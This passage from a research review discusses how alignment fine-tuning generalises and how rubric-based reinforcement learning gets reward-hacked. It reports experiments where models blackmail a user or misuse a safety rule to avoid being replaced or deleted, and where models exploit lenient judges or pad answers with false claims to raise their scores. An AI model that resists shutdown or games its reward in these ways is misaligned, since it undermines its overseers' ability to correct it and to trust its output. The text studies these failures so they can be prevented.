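Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn both what to do and why it is right. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this idea on a behaviour simple enough that they could vary one thing at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B to put the final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it for gift ideas, facts and technical instructions.

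After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these other questions. When each training answer also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%, so stating the general policy helped the behaviour spread. A sentence with no connection to boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised it, to 62.5%. Other filler sentences raised it less, the least effective to 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for these results.

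A comparison between answers with and without reasons can exaggerate the value of the reasons, since adding any sentence might produce some of the gain. Anthropic's honeypot experiment doesn't control for this. It compares two sets of natural answers that probably differ in length and tone as well as in ethical reasoning.

A second set of experiments used a richer behaviour, which was showing concern for animals when they are relevant. The control answers gave the same practical advice, but for ordinary reasons instead of reasons about animal suffering. The model trained on reasons about suffering showed more concern in new situations, which is better evidence that the content of the reasons matters.

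When a stronger model, GPT-4.1, rewrote the training answers and supplied the reasons, the small model learned the behaviour more strongly than when it rewrote the answers itself, but it also lost more accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Anthropic may have avoided much of this extra loss, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data it was later trained on.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

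Text without assistant replies is further still from the honeypots. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented articles, essays and stories that resemble the web pages it saw in pretraining. Anthropic did this before training the model to hold a conversation.

The idea came from Kutasov and colleagues' theory that the fault arises when a model meets an unfamiliar situation and falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training data was ordinary chat, without the tools that the model can use in the honeypots. One experiment supports the theory, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

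Anthropic therefore generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers that discussed Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that acted in keeping with it. Many of the stories described what the character thought and felt during everyday difficulties, such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. The stories didn't target blackmail. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the earlier 22% because the experiment covered only blackmail and used a model with little other safety training.

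Training on the documents required far more text than training on the advice data, and one mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate only to 25%. But documents taught the contents of the constitution better than conversations with the same information did. Models with good recall of the constitution also tended to behave better, although a gap remained between the views they attributed to Claude and the views they gave as their own.

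Anthropic also tested whether the benefit lasted through later training. It trained three of four versions of a small model on the constitution documents, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The three versions kept their advantage. In a separate experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools that were no use for the task to ordinary safety prompts. This small change made performance on the honeypots improve faster, which suggests that variety in the training data helps even when the data don't look much like the test.

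OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of articles and stories about AIs that chose the right action in a fictional dilemma. A second copy was trained on text about AIs that chose the wrong action, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

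On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences faded as the tests became more realistic. In most of the chat tests, the first two models behaved about equally well, and no worse than the third. In tests with tools, all three averaged about the same. On one benchmark of difficult trade-offs, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

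OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end. Anthropic can't rule this out, because it compared good stories with no stories. But in OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on good conduct behaved better than the one trained on bad conduct, so the content seems to have mattered for blackmail, the fault that Anthropic measured. The companies also used different texts, and Anthropic followed the documents with some training in good conduct. Any of these differences might explain why distant data helped in one case and had little effect in the other.

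Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, which they describe as a result on the current tests, not a guarantee of safety. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported concerning behaviour when it explored a broad range of other simulated deployments.

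### Teaching compassion for animals

Animal welfare is in one respect a cleaner test of distant data, because ordinary safety training hardly covers it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on two sets of about 2,500 to 3,000 examples. One set contained memos, research abstracts and news reports in which institutions treated animal welfare as a normal part of good work. The other contained questions about animals with compassionate answers. On ANIMA, a 26-question test of how models reason about animals, the model trained on the documents scored 76.8% and the model trained on the questions and answers scored 40.4%.

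The gap is large, but the format of the data is only one of its possible causes. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). The answers also averaged only 74 tokens each, which leaves little room for the considerations in ANIMA's criteria, such as trade-offs, scientific evidence and later effects on animals. The model trained on them may have learned concern for animals but also learned to answer too briefly to show it.

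What happened next fits that explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh went on to train both models on ordinary questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals:

| Unrelated examples | First trained on documents | First trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The second model gained 11 points from examples that taught it nothing about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the structure of the two sets of answers is responsible. Part of an ANIMA score therefore seems to reflect how a model answers questions, regardless of its views on animals. The first model lost most of its lead within 2,500 examples of later training, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A commercial model would go through far more later training.

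The test was also less independent than one would like. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, helped create ANIMA alongside these experiments. The group chose questions that required reasoning about situations absent from the training data. This is a sensible way to prevent memorisation, but it means the researchers shaped the test while trying to show that documents teach deeper values than answers do. Nobody has yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts.

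A further problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. In another experiment, the researchers had three models write documents from the same template. Training on Gemini's documents led to an ANIMA score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's broad training makes it better at this kind of writing. It is just as possible that the trained model picked up some of Gemini's phrasing, and that a Gemini judge gave higher scores to answers that used it. Grading the same answers with an unrelated judge would help to separate the two explanations.

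The most convincing result comes from comparison with a control model, which was trained on documents about urban density that were made in the same way. After both models were trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. Since the process was the same, the subject of the documents probably explains the difference. The effect of the animal documents may have outlasted the later training, even though their advantage over compassionate answers did not.

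Training on the animal documents also raised the model's score for compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, on a benchmark written by the same group. But the model gave less practical advice and deferred less to users than the control did. Many of the documents contained invented findings, such as research at Berkeley showing that helpful AIs naturally develop empathy for other species. Anthropic told Claude to avoid false claims about the world in its own documents, because a model may later repeat them as fact.

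### The same examples with a different lesson

A set of examples usually fits more than one principle. If an assistant turns down a chance to blackmail someone, it might be following a rule against blackmail, respecting its employer's decision or expecting to be caught. Training on the example alone doesn't determine which of these the model learns.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how a developer can influence the choice. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art,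 transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The fine-tuning data were identical, so the documents must account for the difference. Documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by the cheese examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents also have to state explicitly that the behaviour follows from the value, since mentioning both in the same text isn't enough.

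Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios like the one with Kyle, in which a model handling email learns that it may be replaced. Their documents discussed a specification, a text setting out how the model should behave and why. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools. These are the rates of misbehaviour:

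| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The conversations looked very different from the test, but the specification covered a similar subject because it directly discussed how an AI reacts to being replaced. The result is good evidence that principles can carry over from chat to tasks with tools. It is weaker evidence that the model became more ethical in areas the specification didn't discuss, because these tests covered only one type of misbehaviour.

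The documents' advantage also depended on how much fine-tuning followed. With few examples, they could replace 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B reached almost the same low rate without them, as long as the examples included written-out reasoning. Both rates were then near zero, so the test could no longer show whether the documents still helped.

Explaining the rules also helped. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that gave the reasons for each rule and one that divided each rule into narrower ones. Both reduced misbehaviour, but giving reasons was better at preventing one failure, in which the model twisted a safety rule into an excuse for doing harm. For instance, a model can treat its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule tells it to prevent. Qwen2.5-32B misused rules in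 this way in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the reasons.

In a discussion under *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explains that the Qwen models had already learned to act as assistants before they were trained on the documents. In the cheese experiment and the intended method, the documents come first, so the safety results may not show the method at its best. The researchers also had not tested the method against reinforcement learning, which can put more pressure on a model's behaviour.

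De la Fuente and Conmy later trained the released Qwen3-32B models further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the one that had also been trained on the documents. These figures come from a single run, but the difference is large. They also found that this kind of fine-tuning had lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA. Mixing in ordinary questions that the model had answered itself recovered most of the lost accuracy when they did it from the start of the fine-tuning. When they added such examples afterwards, the accuracy came back but the good behaviour began to fade.

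### When to train on the fault itself

Sometimes the test and the real situation are almost identical. If people are sharing a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, many of them will paste it in unchanged. Training on that prompt then addresses the actual harm, even if what the model learns doesn't carry over to very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems like this, but they rejected it for the honeypots because they saw blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure.

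People alter jailbreaks, so the developer should keep some variants for testing only. The training data should also include harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak, or the model may learn to refuse those too.

The harder matter is deciding whether a fault is narrow in the first place. Suppose a model gives a user in Kenya the number of a US suicide hotline. The fault might be limited to hotlines, or the model might assume that everyone lives in the United States. Three checks would help to tell these apart:

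1. Keep the suspected cause and change the subject. Ask, as a user in Kenya, for the emergency number, the date when taxes are due and the law on tenancy. If the model gets these right, the fault is probably narrow.
2. Look for the cause in the training. OpenAI traced its hotline problem to annotators who preferred answers with the US number, which points to a narrow fault. Anthropic found that its safety data contained almost no tasks with tools, which predicts trouble in many such tasks, whether or not they involve blackmail.
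3. Try a small direct fix, then repeat the first check. If the hotline answers improve but the answers about taxes and tenancy are still wrong, the fix has removed only a symptom.

The first and third checks depend on choosing the right neighbouring behaviours, which is hard to do by intuition. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how far each model moved on 66 values. They used scenarios in which two values conflict. If a is the original model's rate of siding with a value and a′ is the trained model's rate, the effect is (a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise and (a′ − a) / a for a fall. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25 because it closes a quarter of the gap to 100%.

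Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity while it applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for such a method. So a developer who trains a model to be more caring can't safely assume that only kindness and patience will change. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Comparing internal activity could help developers choose which other behaviours to test, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

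Even when a fault is a symptom of a deeper problem, training directly against it may be worthwhile while the developer works on the cause. But the original test is then no longer a good way to detect that problem. After Anthropic trained on scenarios like its honeypots, a low blackmail rate no longer showed whether the broader problem remained. A developer who trains this way needs a second test of the same weakness, in a different form, before the training begins.

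## How a model learns to satisfy the rubric instead of the aim

When a rubric supplies the reward, the score can rise without the answers improving. One cause is a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose a question asks about a herbal remedy, and the rubric requires the answer to say that the only trial was small. The model writes that "research has its limits", and the judge wrongly accepts this as meeting the criterion. Another cause is a gap in the rubric. The model says that the trial was small but adds two pages about other herbs, some of it false, and no criterion deducts points for the addition. A more accurate judge would deny the first answer credit for the criterion but would still give the second full marks.

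In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score must come from the judging. The panel also compared answers without seeing the criteria, to find out what the rubrics missed.

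### Credit for criteria the model has not met

To track mistaken credit, Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the model 25 training steps apart. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met in the later version but not in the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

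Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria in the answer about the herbal remedy:

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel judges who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| States that the only trial was small | 8 | 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts | 4 | 0 |
| Lists possible side effects | 4 | 2 |

Only the first criterion counts as exploitation, so the rate is 8 / (8 + 4 + 4), or 50%. The measure is deliberately conservative, because a criterion doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel judge dissents.

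Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while the training judge's score kept rising. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

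The trend is more informative than the level, because judges make random errors and some new credit will be mistaken even if the model has learned no tricks. Some of the 15% to 21% may also be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, the panel's members agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, with macro F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9 against its 80.2. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on the same test, which doesn't look much worse. A small difference between judges before training can evidently become a large one once a model is optimising against them.

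HealthBench provides an outside check because physicians wrote its criteria and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6% at step 450. The fall is modest, but it supports the view that the later gains in the weak judge's scores were not real improvements.

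Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of mistaken credit and sorted them into three kinds of error. For the herbal remedy, they might look like this:

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says that the trial was small and had no control group | Says only that it was small |
| Infers something the answer doesn't say | 34.6% | Warns that the remedy may interact with blood thinners | Suggests asking a pharmacist |
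| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | States that the only trial had twenty participants | Says that research on herbs is limited |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar. The mix also changed little during training, so the model seems to have produced more of the same errors instead of finding new kinds. The grading instructions already required the judge to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so a firmer instruction may not help much. Splitting bundled criteria might help, since answers that met only one of two joint conditions made up almost a third of all cases.

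*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a similar error, in which a generic statement gets the same score as the specific content the criterion requires. Training then reinforces the vague answer as much as the precise one.

The two judges compared in these runs differ in many ways. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one known bias at a time. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and separately tracked the score without this bonus. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. A small model trained on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training. This is direct evidence that a judge's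 bias can make a model worse than it was before training.

The model began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it started at about step 116 for favoured words and step 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation tends to begin earlier when the favoured feature already appears more often in good answers, presumably because training reinforces the two together. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that a longer run would expose.

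### Finding the point to stop

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge:

1. Put the rubric in the model's system prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Measure how probable the model finds those answers, word by word, with the rubric in view.
3. Measure how probable it finds the same answers without the rubric.
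4. Subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the model has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write when shown it. There is plenty of room for this change, since before any training the panel gave the medical model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't.

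Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it did not reveal the drop in the panel's score. In the medical run with the weak judge and its two larger versions, stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training judge's score peaked.

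The savings are small, but the method uses little enough compute to run throughout training. Its main weakness is that it treats the model's own answers to the rubric as the target. If the rubric encourages padding, a model that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve.

### Full marks for a worse answer

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained under the strong judge and compared it with the original model on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without them, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

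| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more of what the rubrics required but also contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly varied with how well an answer met the criteria for what to include, so much of the harm seems to come from the number of claims.

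This comparison is also biased, because the instructions for judging without a rubric said that a long list with several mistakes should score lower than a short, accurate answer. The judges were therefore told to penalise the faults that the trained model had developed. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. In addition, no doctors or patients rated the answers.

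The result also varies with the questions. On HealthBench conversations, the trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. On science questions, again under the strong judge, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

One possible explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to an answer, showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

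The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer might mislead.

Even so, the link between the rubric weights and the worse answers is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a second model with more weight on avoidance, and they ran each setting only once. They note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model tested there was the same one, trained on the same RubricHub rubrics, and the ratings without a rubric didn't use HealthBench's criteria, so the balance of those criteria can't explain why the ratings fell less. A fair test would keep the same questions and change the weights used in training.

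Adding penalties may not be enough either. They made RubricHub's training slightly worse, apparently because the judge applied them poorly.

### Points that make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. If a parent writes "My baby has a fever", an answer that doesn't clearly say when to seek urgent care can recover the lost points by mentioning fluids, rest and room temperature.

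The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's reply about the baby was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

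Changing the scoring but not the wording of the criteria recovered about a third of the lost score. The new scoring grouped related criteria and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length can't be the whole problem.

A test on the untrained model's answers shows why adding up points is risky. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could run a similar check before training by making a few such edits to sample answers and seeing whether the reward moves in the right direction.

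The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the score on the criteria for each conversation to 35.0. Both scores are better than with ordinary rubric training, but the first is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The way points are combined therefore explains part of the drop, and missing criteria could explain some of the rest.

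The experiment also gives reason to be careful with judges that see no rubric. In medicine, two such judges preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, one preferred it in 1.2% and the other in 90.3%. In creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, so training on a rubric doesn't make answers worse in every field.

### Why errors about the best answers matter most

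Researchers had measured the same rise and fall before rubric rewards became common. In the 2022 experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large reward model played the part of human preferences. Smaller reward models learned from its choices and then supplied the training reward. As training went on, the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted the formula

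true score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the fall. A penalty for drifting worked much like stopping early, and didn't raise the true score available at a given distance.

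The formula describes the fall but doesn't show which of the reward's errors cause it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the reward's errors on the highest-scoring answers matter most.

The argument starts from a standard result. If training maximises a reward r with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 1 by about 150 times as much as that of an answer that scores 0.5. The trained model will then rarely give a low-scoring answer, so it hardly matters whether the reward ranks two bad answers correctly.

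Zhang and colleagues make this exact by measuring quality as a rank, so that the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If q(u) is the true quality of answers that receive reward u, the average quality after training is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Suppose one reward ranks the worst 40% of answers in reverse order and gets the rest right, while another reverses the best 40%. The formula gives these averages:

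| Strength of the drift penalty (β) | Average reward | True quality, worst 40% reversed | True quality, best 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

A weaker penalty allows harder optimisation. Errors about bad answers do almost no harm, and the harm shrinks as training continues. With errors about good answers, true quality rises to about 0.70 and then falls towards 0.60, even though the reward keeps rising. True quality rose and fell in the same way in the 2022 experiments.

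The theory simplifies real training by assuming that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality. Under that assumption, two equally good answers get the same reward even if one is longer, so the theory explains the danger of misranking good answers better than it explains padding.

Rubrics often fail to distinguish between two strong answers because both meet the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4.1 two high-scoring answers and asked it for criteria that would separate them. In one medical case, the new criterion required the answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging, which only one of the two did. Repeating this with four pairs from a varied set of strong models raised the rubrics' accuracy in choosing between strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than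 guessing.

Qwen3-8B-Base scored 35.1% on HealthBench when trained with the improved rubrics, compared with 30.0% when trained with the initial ones. The model trained with the improved rubrics also did better in head-to-head comparisons, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged those comparisons, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence. In longer runs, the improved rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

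### Using a stronger judge

The most direct remedy for mistaken credit is a better judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, using the strong judge also reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. However, even a judge that never made a mistake would reward the padding that a rubric allows.

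Running the judge is expensive because it must grade every answer written during training. Smaller models may offer a compromise. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, close to the 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model with it. Developers choosing a judge should check how often it gives credit by mistake, separately from its overall agreement. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never withheld credit that the panel would have given, but in 37.1% of its medical verdicts it gave credit that the panel rejected.

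### Adding criteria during training

Developers can't foresee every bad habit, but they can look for new ones as they appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this at every training step. For each question, another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, usually about eight per question once duplicates are removed. The judge then scores the answers on both the old and new criteria.

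One of the original rubrics gave credit for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that added an irrelevant remark about acid scored as highly as one that didn't. The new criteria can give the answer without the remark a higher score, and some explicitly discourage excessive detail.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, which also has a version that adjusts for the length of answers:

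| Training | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed human criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human criteria plus new ones during training | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The fixed criteria raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the length-adjusted win rate, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write longer answers. Adding criteria during training produced a real gain, but one much smaller than the headline figure. In a separate run on expert questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, was 38.1% with the new criteria and 36.2% without them.

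Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking directly, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from preventing it and how much from a more detailed rubric. The new criteria also reflect o3-mini's judgments of what counts as an improvement. If those judgments favour a bad habit, the method may reward it more.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards learned from preferences. An AI reviewer looks only for flaws in the higher-scoring answers, such as padding or formulaic openings, and writes a penalty for each. This more directly addresses the shortage of criteria describing what to avoid, provided the judge can apply the penalties accurately.

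### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the rubric as it is but omits a random part of it at each training step. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared fairly. This is meant to stop a trick aimed at one criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised", from earning points every time. Omitting 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

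GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded answers on two other benchmarks every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria omitted | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
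| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Omitting criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the ResearchQA score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria omitted and 16.4 points with 50% omitted. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points higher than the late average with criteria omitted. Omitting criteria is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is. A stopping signal that takes little compute, such as the self-internalization gap, might help more, and the two could be combined.

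Omitting criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates, because a model can still earn points with a trick if any one of them remains. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being omitted, the chance of removing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried omitting similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

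The evidence for the medical gains is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With half the criteria omitted, the first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The largest reported gain from omitting similar criteria together, 2.8 points, comes from comparing the second runs of the two methods. In the first runs, this method scored 1.1 points lower than the other. The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are larger at 8 billion parameters and appear at all three model sizes.

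Dropout also can't add a criterion that was missing from the rubric. Claude graded the answers with rubrics too, so the experiment is a better measure of resistance to a lenient judge than of overall quality.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also search for loopholes before the model has a chance to find them. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced in October 2026, does this in up to seven rounds for each question:

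1. Attack: a language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. Check: a judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. Repair: another model revises the rubric so that it catches the fault.
4. Review: the judge confirms that the bad answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work.

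A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. Repairs mostly improve existing criteria instead of making the list longer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best rival method reached 74.0%, and rubrics written in a single attempt reached 70.1%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a full bad answer, presumably because some of the repairs then addressed problems that no real answer would have.

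Three small models trained with the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other machine-written rubrics. Many of the leads were narrow. For example, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, against 42.2% for the best rival. The RubricArmor models led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which is indirect evidence that they relied less on padding. But the researchers didn't track the training reward alongside an independent measure of quality, so the experiment doesn't establish whether reward hacking started later or became less severe.

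The method also relies on the quality judge to recognise faults. False claims that the judge misses go unpenalised, and good features that it mistakes for faults may lose points. The attacker gets only seven attempts per question, whereas a model trained on the scale of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues writes roughly a million answers and can reuse any trick that works. So some loopholes will probably still appear only during training.

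## When the model learns to recognise the test

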